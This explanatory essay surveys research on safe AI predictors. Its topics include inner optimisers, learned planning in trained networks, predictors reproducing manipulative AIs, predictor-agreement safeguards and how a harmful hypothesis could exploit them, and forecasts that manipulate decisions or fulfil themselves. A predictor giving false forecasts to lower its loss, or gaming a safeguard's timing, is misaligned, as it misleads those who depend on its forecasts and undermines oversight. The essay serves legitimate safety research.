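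Preferring simple networks may not be enough to exclude inner optimisers. An inner optimiser needs a goal and a way to plan as well as a description of the world, so it should take more code than an ordinary predictor. But if the world includes people who pursue goals, an accurate predictor already has to represent goals and planning to forecast what they will do. Demski suspects that a short piece of extra code might turn almost any predictor into a harmful one. If so, the difference in length would be too small to provide much protection.

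### Choosing what to compute

Yudkowsky's argument that good calculation involves choices, covered in the discussion of tools and agents, has a more specific version about predictors. In this version, the part of a predictor that makes these choices has accuracy as its goal, so by the instrumental convergence thesis it would try to take control of resources outside the computer.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the conclusion depends on what the chooser believes its actions can affect. In a narrow model, its choices affect only the current computation, until the prediction comes out. In a wide model, they also affect the outside world. Both models fit all the chooser's experience, because its earlier choices had no visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished. The narrow model is much simpler, so the chooser has little reason to take the wide one seriously. The chooser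 also loses nothing by ignoring later events, since its goal is to get the current prediction right.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor with detailed knowledge of the Earth, including the computer it runs on, would still need an extra rule to form the wide model. Its knowledge covers only what the computer actually does, but to choose between actions, the chooser also needs to know what would happen if it did something else. The extra rule would connect each possible action to a change in the modelled computer, which makes the wide model more complex. Hardware faults could in principle let a computation affect its surroundings, but the chooser would have no reason to look for them until one had a visible effect.

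This seems a good answer for a sealed predictor. It is much weaker for one that can search the web while it works, because its choices will have regularly affected things outside the computation, and only a model that includes those effects would fit its experience. This is another reason to keep such tools out of the predictor.

Cohen and Hutter also make a more general argument about systems trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let people die out would therefore be a very poor imitation, while an advanced imitator should imitate well. Because training aims directly at behaviour that is safe in this respect, they ask anyone who predicts a catastrophe to justify each step with great care. This demand is reasonable, but the argument holds only if the imitation is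 also good in rare situations, because a single disastrous action can affect an imitation's average quality as little as one false forecast affects average accuracy.

People on AI safety forums disagree about whether training would remove a harmful goal before it became dangerous. Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent, making many small adjustments to reduce its errors on a fixed set of data. Some argue that a half-formed inner optimiser would sometimes give a false prediction to influence events, and the next adjustments would weaken whatever had caused the error. Others argue that a network too weak to plan such manipulation would make no errors of this kind, and that once it could plan, it would also plan to behave well in training.

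Critics answer that this skips the intermediate stages. A network that was only fairly good at recognising training would make mistakes, and gradient descent would then adjust the network in response. Critics also point out that a network that behaves well in training could do anything afterwards, such as crash or print a picture of a paperclip, so anyone who expects it to pursue a goal needs a specific reason. The usual reason is that training rewards general problem-solving, which a network may later apply to new opportunities. This makes pursuing a goal more likely than printing a picture of a paperclip, but it doesn't show that the goal would conflict with accurate prediction.

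### Search found inside trained networks

Researchers have found planning inside several networks that no one programmed to plan. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the chess program Leela's network without the search that normally accompanies it. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with its activity on the squares of future moves also disrupted its choice of the current move.

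In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence of a full planning process in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network had learned by trial and error, without a separate world model. The researchers could read its planned routes from its internal activity, watch it improve those routes, and change its moves by altering the plan directly.

Language models can also look ahead. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku often had candidate rhyming words active before it began the second line of a couplet. In one example, the planned word was "rabbit", and when researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

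These results make it harder to claim that a trained network is only a collection of reflexes. However, Leela and the Sokoban network searched for ways to do what training had rewarded, and Haiku searched for a good way to continue a poem. None of the experiments found a goal that conflicted with the training objective, or a network that predicted well in order to be wrong later. But they don't rule out either, because researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large network.

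### Accurate predictions of other AIs

Even a predictor that works exactly as its designers intended can be dangerous if it has to predict a dangerous system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines language models as predictors of what would appear in their training data. A user might request a research article from 2050 to learn about discoveries that haven't been made yet. By then, AI systems may be writing most research, and some of them may be trying to manipulate their readers. If so, an accurate prediction of the article may contain the manipulation.

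Asking about the present does not necessarily avoid this. Suppose a town requests a flood-control plan far better than any that exists. The predictor estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that human engineers would produce such a plan this year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a manipulative AI would. Given that the plan exists, there is about a 91% chance that the AI wrote it, so the predictor will probably write what that AI would write. For an ordinary plan that engineers would produce with probability 1 in 10, the chance that the AI wrote it would be only about 0.1%. The more impressive the requested result, the more likely it may be that something other than a person produced it.

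Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the work of people in situations where no advanced AI is involved. The user can make this more credible by adding details such as the document's source and date, but these are only evidence to the predictor, since a web page that claims a human author may still have been written by an AI. They also note that a model asked for a document from 2050 may write what a person today would write while pretending that the year was 2050, instead of predicting the future. GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, seemed to do this.

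The reservoir agent runs a much greater risk if it asks for the gate schedule that the best controller of 2050 would use, and then carries it out, than if it asks only for the chance of rain. The action would then come from a prediction of another agent, and the reservoir agent would never have used its own utility function to compare it with the alternatives. The agent could instead add the schedule to its candidate actions and score it like any other. The forecasts used to score it must not come from another prediction of what the same controller would write, or the controller could influence those too.

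Another agent can also exploit accurate prediction without supplying any text. Suppose an AI controls a dam upstream and has bound itself to release a flood unless the reservoir agent opens its gate. An accurate predictor forecasts that disaster is likely if the gate stays closed, so the agent opens it. Better prediction alone would not solve this problem, because a forecast that ignored the threat would be wrong. In a discussion of Demski's post, a commenter used a similar case to argue that the designers had specified the task badly, because they had not decided what the agent should do about such threats. Demski thinks the case can also count as a problem of goals inside the predictor.

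### Requiring several predictors to agree

If one predictor might have a goal of its own, an agent can consult several and act only when they agree. Demski describes a version that Michael Cohen had proposed as a solution to the problem of inner optimisers. The agent keeps, say, the 100 most plausible hypotheses. It accepts a prediction if all of them agree and otherwise asks a person for feedback, which it uses to discard hypotheses that were wrong. If at least one of the 100 is harmless and always accurate, the harmful ones can prevent agreement but can't get a false prediction accepted. The pessimistic imitator described earlier applies the same idea to actions.

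Demski raises five difficulties:

- Running 100 predictors takes about 100 times as much computation. If only one predictor in 10,000 is safe, the agent needs around 10,000 of them.
- Networks trained in the same way may all have the same fault. If each has an independent 10% chance of being safe, 44 networks give a 99% chance that at least one is. If they are all safe or all unsafe together, the chance stays at 10% however many there are.
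- The accurate hypothesis must never do worse than a lucky rival, or the agent may discard it. In a complicated world, no hypothesis of manageable size may be that good.
- A harmful hypothesis can decide when the agent asks for help. It could make a self-driving car stop for advice in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.
- Requests for help become rare over time, but there is no practical limit on how long the agent may have to wait for the last one.

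Demski regards control over the timing of requests as the most serious of these. The reservoir agent could make fewer requests by requiring forecasts to agree on the action instead of the exact probability. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.30 both favour holding, so the agent need not ask which is right, while forecasts of 0.30 and 0.45 favour different actions. When no one answers in time, it could also use a safe default, such as half-opening the gate, which is never far from the best choice at these forecasts. Many decisions have no such middle option.

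Xu mentions choosing the universal machine at random, using very detailed historical data, as a defence against simulated civilisations. The civilisations would then find it hard to work out which version of the predictor to target. The defence fails if they have enough computing power to simulate the history, and it does not protect against goals that arise in training.

### Scientist AI

In February 2025, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a predictor called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by averaging over these theories, and would state how uncertain each answer is. Neither part would have goals in the world. The system could advise scientists. It could also estimate the chance that a separate agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too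 high. Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero later that year to develop the approach.

The design most directly addresses the prediction of other AIs. It aims to explain why someone wrote a text, not to produce more text like it, so it could treat a manipulative document as evidence about its author's motives. But like Solomonoff's predictor, it averages over theories, and some of those theories might contain agents who try to influence the result. In practice, neural networks would have to approximate the average, and their training might give them goals. The proposal gives researchers a clear target, a predictor that reports honest probabilities and has no goals, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

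### How a time limit can help or harm

Limiting the predictor's running time is the easiest of these safeguards to enforce. A strict limit rules out simulated universes that need billions of years to produce intelligent life. It also leaves less time to plan a deception. If all the other parts of a network contribute to accuracy, a part that has to plan a deception may not be worth its running time.

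The most efficient way to predict well may be a compact search for ways to reach a goal. Suppose the predictor has to forecast which of three settings a human operator upstream will choose, given 30 gauges that each read high or low. A table of his responses would need about a billion entries, one for each combination of readings, and most combinations would never have occurred before. A small program that represents what the operator wants and compares the three settings could handle all of them. Tight limits on size and time would therefore favour the program that searches.

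That program is harmless as long as the predictor uses it only to forecast the operator, but the same machinery could serve some other goal with few changes. A tight time budget also makes it more useful to choose carefully what to compute, and that task might give rise to a goal-directed chooser. Demski reports that some people expect time limits to make the problem worse for this reason, but thinks too little is known to say which effect is larger.

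Demski also warns that a harmful computation can be spread over many predictions. If a deception needs a million steps and the limit is 1,000 steps per forecast, a predictor that saves its intermediate results can finish in 1,000 forecasts, which takes less than three years at one forecast a night. A designer can make this harder by erasing the predictor's memory after each forecast. The agent's log must also leave out the predictor's past forecasts, because small variations in their digits could store the intermediate results.

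## How predictions steer the agent and change what they predict

A predictor can also influence events without an inner optimiser's hidden goal, if its designers reward it for accuracy and some events are easier to predict than others. Designers measure accuracy with a *scoring rule*, a formula that scores a predictor's stated probabilities against what then happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the predictor's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This rule is *proper*, meaning that a predictor minimises its expected loss by reporting its true estimate. But the proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. This assumption fails in the decision loop, because the agent uses the forecasts to choose an action and then sees only that action's result.

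### Forecasts about actions not taken

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.02, and the predictor estimates both correctly. If it reports these estimates, the agent takes A, and the predictor's expected log loss is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. If it reports 0.01 for A and the truth for B, the agent takes B, and the expected loss is −(0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.98 ln 0.98) = 0.10. The false report lowers the loss because B nearly always fails, which makes its result easy to forecast. The agent's chance of success falls from 70% to 2%, and because the agent never tries A, it gets no evidence that the forecast for A was false.

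Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010 and proved that if an agent always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor will reveal the best action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a traffic forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict. He announces a terrible jam there, and all the drivers take Route B. His forecast for Route B turns out to be right, so anyone who checked his record would find no mistakes.

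Prediction markets have the same weakness. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to be profitable. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, which gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

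If the predictor underestimates A by mistake, the error can persist, as with a dogmatic prior, because the agent avoids A and so doesn't see the evidence that would correct it. A few trials of A would fix this, but they may not correct a predictor that gains from the false forecast, as the next remedy shows.

The reservoir agent mostly avoids the problem, because it sees how much rain fell whichever gate setting it chose. Its designer can score the rain forecast every night and work out afterwards what each setting would have been worth. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves a similar result for advisers. If an outcome doesn't depend on the advice, an adviser can be rewarded with what the recommended action would have been worth given that outcome, even if nobody follows the recommendation. The adviser then does best by recommending the best action. This doesn't help with forecasts of an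 action's effects, such as the damage released water does downstream.

### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

An agent can check forecasts for every action by sometimes choosing at random, but randomness alone may not stop a false forecast from having a lower expected loss than a true one. Suppose the agent takes the action with the worse forecast 1% of the time. In the example, the predictor's expected loss is then 0.61 if it reports the truth and 0.13 if it falsely reports 0.01 for A.

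Chen and colleagues therefore divide each score by the probability that the agent would choose the action it took. A loss on an action that the agent takes 1% of the time is thus multiplied by 100. On average, the predictor's loss is the same as if the agent had tried both actions and scored both forecasts. The truthful report now has an expected loss of 0.61 + 0.10 = 0.71, and the false report has an expected loss of 3.32. Chen and colleagues compare the agent to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If he might pick any question, and gives more weight to those he rarely picks, students have no reason to neglect any.

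They also prove that a decision market can give this incentive in full only if every action, even one that would destroy the dam, has some chance of being chosen, however small. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the agent will wait 10,000 decisions on average to check the forecast once, and that check may destroy the town's dam.

Boeken and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require random choices. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast *f* and a true probability *q*, the expected loss is

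(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second comes from randomness in the outcome, and it is the predictor's only reason to prefer predictable actions. It is 0.21 for A and about 0.02 for B. If the designer sees at least two outcomes of each action under the same forecast, she can estimate this term without bias and subtract it. The predictor then gains nothing by steering the agent to B. The correction doesn't guarantee a good choice, however, because the predictor can still give a false forecast for A without penalty if the agent chooses B.

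### Paying the predictor in utility

Another remedy is to give the predictor a share of the agent's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. They show that any scoring rule that rewards the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares that pay in proportion to the utility the project achieves.

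The expert also reveals the expected utility if the price of the shares rises with the number bought. Suppose an expert who reports an expected utility of *r* receives

*r* × *u* − *r*²/2,

where *u* is the utility the agent actually gets. The first term is the payment from *r* shares and the second is their price. If the true expected utility is *m*, the expert's expected pay is highest when *r* = *m*, at *m*²/2. With a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, recommending A and reporting 0.7 earns 0.245 on average, while recommending B earns at most 0.0002. Reporting 0.5 for A earns only 0.225.

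Such a rule can't reward the expert for getting anything else right. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for accuracy about, say, the probability of a particular outcome would in some cases favour a worse action that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that if the designer knows the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, she can add an accuracy bonus of at most Δ without changing the recommendation. The reservoir agent can't rely on such a gap, because two of its actions tie when the chance of heavy rain is 1/3 or 0.40. Even without the gap, a bonus of at most Δ can't lower the agent's expected utility by more than Δ, so a small bonus seems a reasonable compromise.

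The main drawback is that a designer who changes the utility function must also change the predictor's reward. That is possible for a machine with an explicit utility function, but much harder when people use the forecasts to make decisions and can't write down what they value.

### Competing predictors

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids specifying a utility function by making two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. An easily predicted action raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so no predictor gains by steering the agent towards it.

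The agent also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. In one version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose two predictors both report 0.01 for A, so the agent takes B and both score zero. If one instead reported the true probability, 0.70, the agent would take A and that predictor would beat its rival by 3.23 − 0.61 = 2.62 points on average. Exaggerating B doesn't work either, because a rival can report the truth about B and score higher when the agent takes it anyway. In equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the agent takes the best action and has accurate forecasts for it.

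Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. An ordinary training process is therefore unlikely to provide the right incentive by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that rewarded predictors for their effect on the choice. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and utility kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than ending the reward for it, provided the two competing forecasts differed. Hudson describes this as a toy environment, and because the reward for influencing the choice was built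 into the training, the experiment doesn't measure how often manipulation would otherwise arise.

The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. If they make honest errors, believing the most favourable forecast makes the optimiser's curse worse. If two forecasts are each right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, the higher one is too high by 0.56*s* on average. With exactly two predictors, the agent can avoid this by averaging their forecasts, and Hudson proves that the incentive still works for ordinary expected-utility preferences.

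### Forecasts that other people read

So far, forecasts have affected events only through the agent's choice, but a published forecast can also change what other people do. A forecast is *self-consistent* if the event has the stated probability once people have seen the forecast. Suppose a bank run has probability 0.3 when the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.99 otherwise, because a high forecast makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 are both self-consistent. The expected logarithmic loss is 0.61 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so a predictor that chooses its forecast for accuracy will publish 0.99 and make the run almost certain.

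The forecast that earns the most reward is often inaccurate. Suppose a town's forecast of a water shortage makes residents hoard water. If the forecast is 0.80, the real chance of a shortage is also 0.80, and each point added to the forecast raises the real chance by a quarter of a point. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.160. A forecast of 0.95 raises the real chance to about 0.84 and has an expected loss of 0.149. This loss is lower, even though the forecast is 11 points too high, because the shortage has become more certain.

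Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under mild assumptions the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For events with two outcomes, they construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes, but these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

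Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government introduces social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be right because each specifies the policy in advance. But the government will see the result of only one policy, so the forecast for the other can't be checked.

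Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this subject *performative prediction* in 2020. They call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss after people respond to it, and *performatively stable* if retraining it on the resulting data would not change it. In the water example, the forecast of 0.95 is optimal and the forecast of 0.80 is stable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which engineers fit a model and its use then changes the data.

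People may respond in this way even to a poor predictor. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI system repeatedly predicted what participants would do. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it, although its policy never changed. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor has improved. The experiment shows that predictions can partly fulfil themselves, but it doesn't test whether training would reward a system for making such predictions, because this system wasn't learning.

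A predictor's accuracy among existing users can also be a poor guide to its accuracy for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the training sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. It finds a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

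### Which kinds of training reward influence

Whether a predictor will exploit its influence depends on how its designers train it. In the water example, a small increase in the forecast *f* changes the expected quadratic loss at the rate

2(*f* − *q*) + (1 − 2*f*) × d*q*/d*f*,

where *q* is the real chance of a shortage and d*q*/d*f* is the effect of the forecast on it, here 0.25. The first term measures accuracy with the world held fixed, and the second measures the benefit of changing the world. At the self-consistent forecast of 0.80, the first term is zero and the second is −0.15, so raising the forecast reduces the loss. Training that treats each outcome as given uses only the first term and stops at 0.80. Training that includes the second goes on to 0.95.

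| Training set-up | Does it reward influence? |
|---|---|
| Correct forecasts using a fixed set of old records | No |
| Publish forecasts, then correct each one towards the outcome that followed | No, but the forecasts may still settle on a harmful self-consistent value |
| Reward the predictor for its total accuracy over a series of questions, including the effects of earlier answers | Yes |
| Use many predictors and keep those with the best records | Yes, if their own forecasts affected those records |
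| Search for the forecast with the best expected score after publication | Yes |

The third set-up can reward a false answer even when that answer doesn't lower the loss on its own question. Suppose a false landslide warning on Monday would close a road for the week. The warning would add 0.3 to Monday's loss, but the closure would make six later traffic forecasts trivial and lower the loss on each by 0.2. A predictor trained to minimize the week's total loss would issue the warning, because it reduces that total by 0.9, while a predictor that minimizes the loss on each question separately would not.

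The second set-up can cause harm without rewarding it. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. If engineers keep replacing the forecast with the probability it produced, a first forecast of 0.5 falls to 0.1 and one of 0.7 rises to 0.9, so the starting point determines whether a run becomes likely. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* points out that a predictor can reach a self-consistent forecast without any model of itself. If its operators keep asking the same question, and each answer becomes part of the data for the next, the answers may stop changing only when they reach such a forecast.

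In 2019, Demski turned this disagreement about training into *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a powerful prediction machine. An intern argues that the machine will have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. A mathematician objects that its training only moves each forecast towards what happened, which may never lead to a stable forecast. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, whose traders can profit by causing events that the others don't expect. The story doesn't settle who is right, and the table suggests that each character is describing a different kind of training.

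The economist's point also shows a limit of Hudson's remedy. Competing predictors gain nothing from an event that all of them foresee, but a predictor that could secretly cause an event its rivals didn't foresee would beat them. Hudson's proofs exclude this case by assuming that the predictors share the same knowledge and can affect events only through the agent's choice.

Training on old records is the safest set-up in the table, but it doesn't determine how the predictor will behave once people act on its forecasts. Hudson notes that a model trained only on history might generalise badly when it can detect that its forecasts now have effects. Training on old records would have neither penalised nor rewarded a tendency to exploit those effects, so the concern is weaker than it would be if training rewarded the tendency directly.

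### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Before each question, a random draw determines whether the answer will be hidden. If it is hidden, an automatic process later sets the oracle's reward by comparing the answer with what happened. If people read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever happens. It therefore gains nothing from influencing its readers, and its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

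Scoring only the hidden answers makes learning slow. If the device hides one answer in 100 and the reservoir agent asks one question a night, the oracle gets about four scored answers a year. The agent also has to act without the hidden answers, though a safe default, such as half-opening the gate, can limit the harm. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves the agent without a forecast more often.

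Another problem is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle would predict many cases, the government would introduce distancing, and few cases would follow. The forecast is still useful as a warning, but it doesn't cover what will happen after the government responds. An agent that compares actions has a similar difficulty. If it always half-opens the gate when the answer is hidden, the scored answers contain no evidence about downstream damage from a fully open gate. To get that evidence, the designer would have to vary the default at random, so on some nights the agent would fully open the gate without a forecast.
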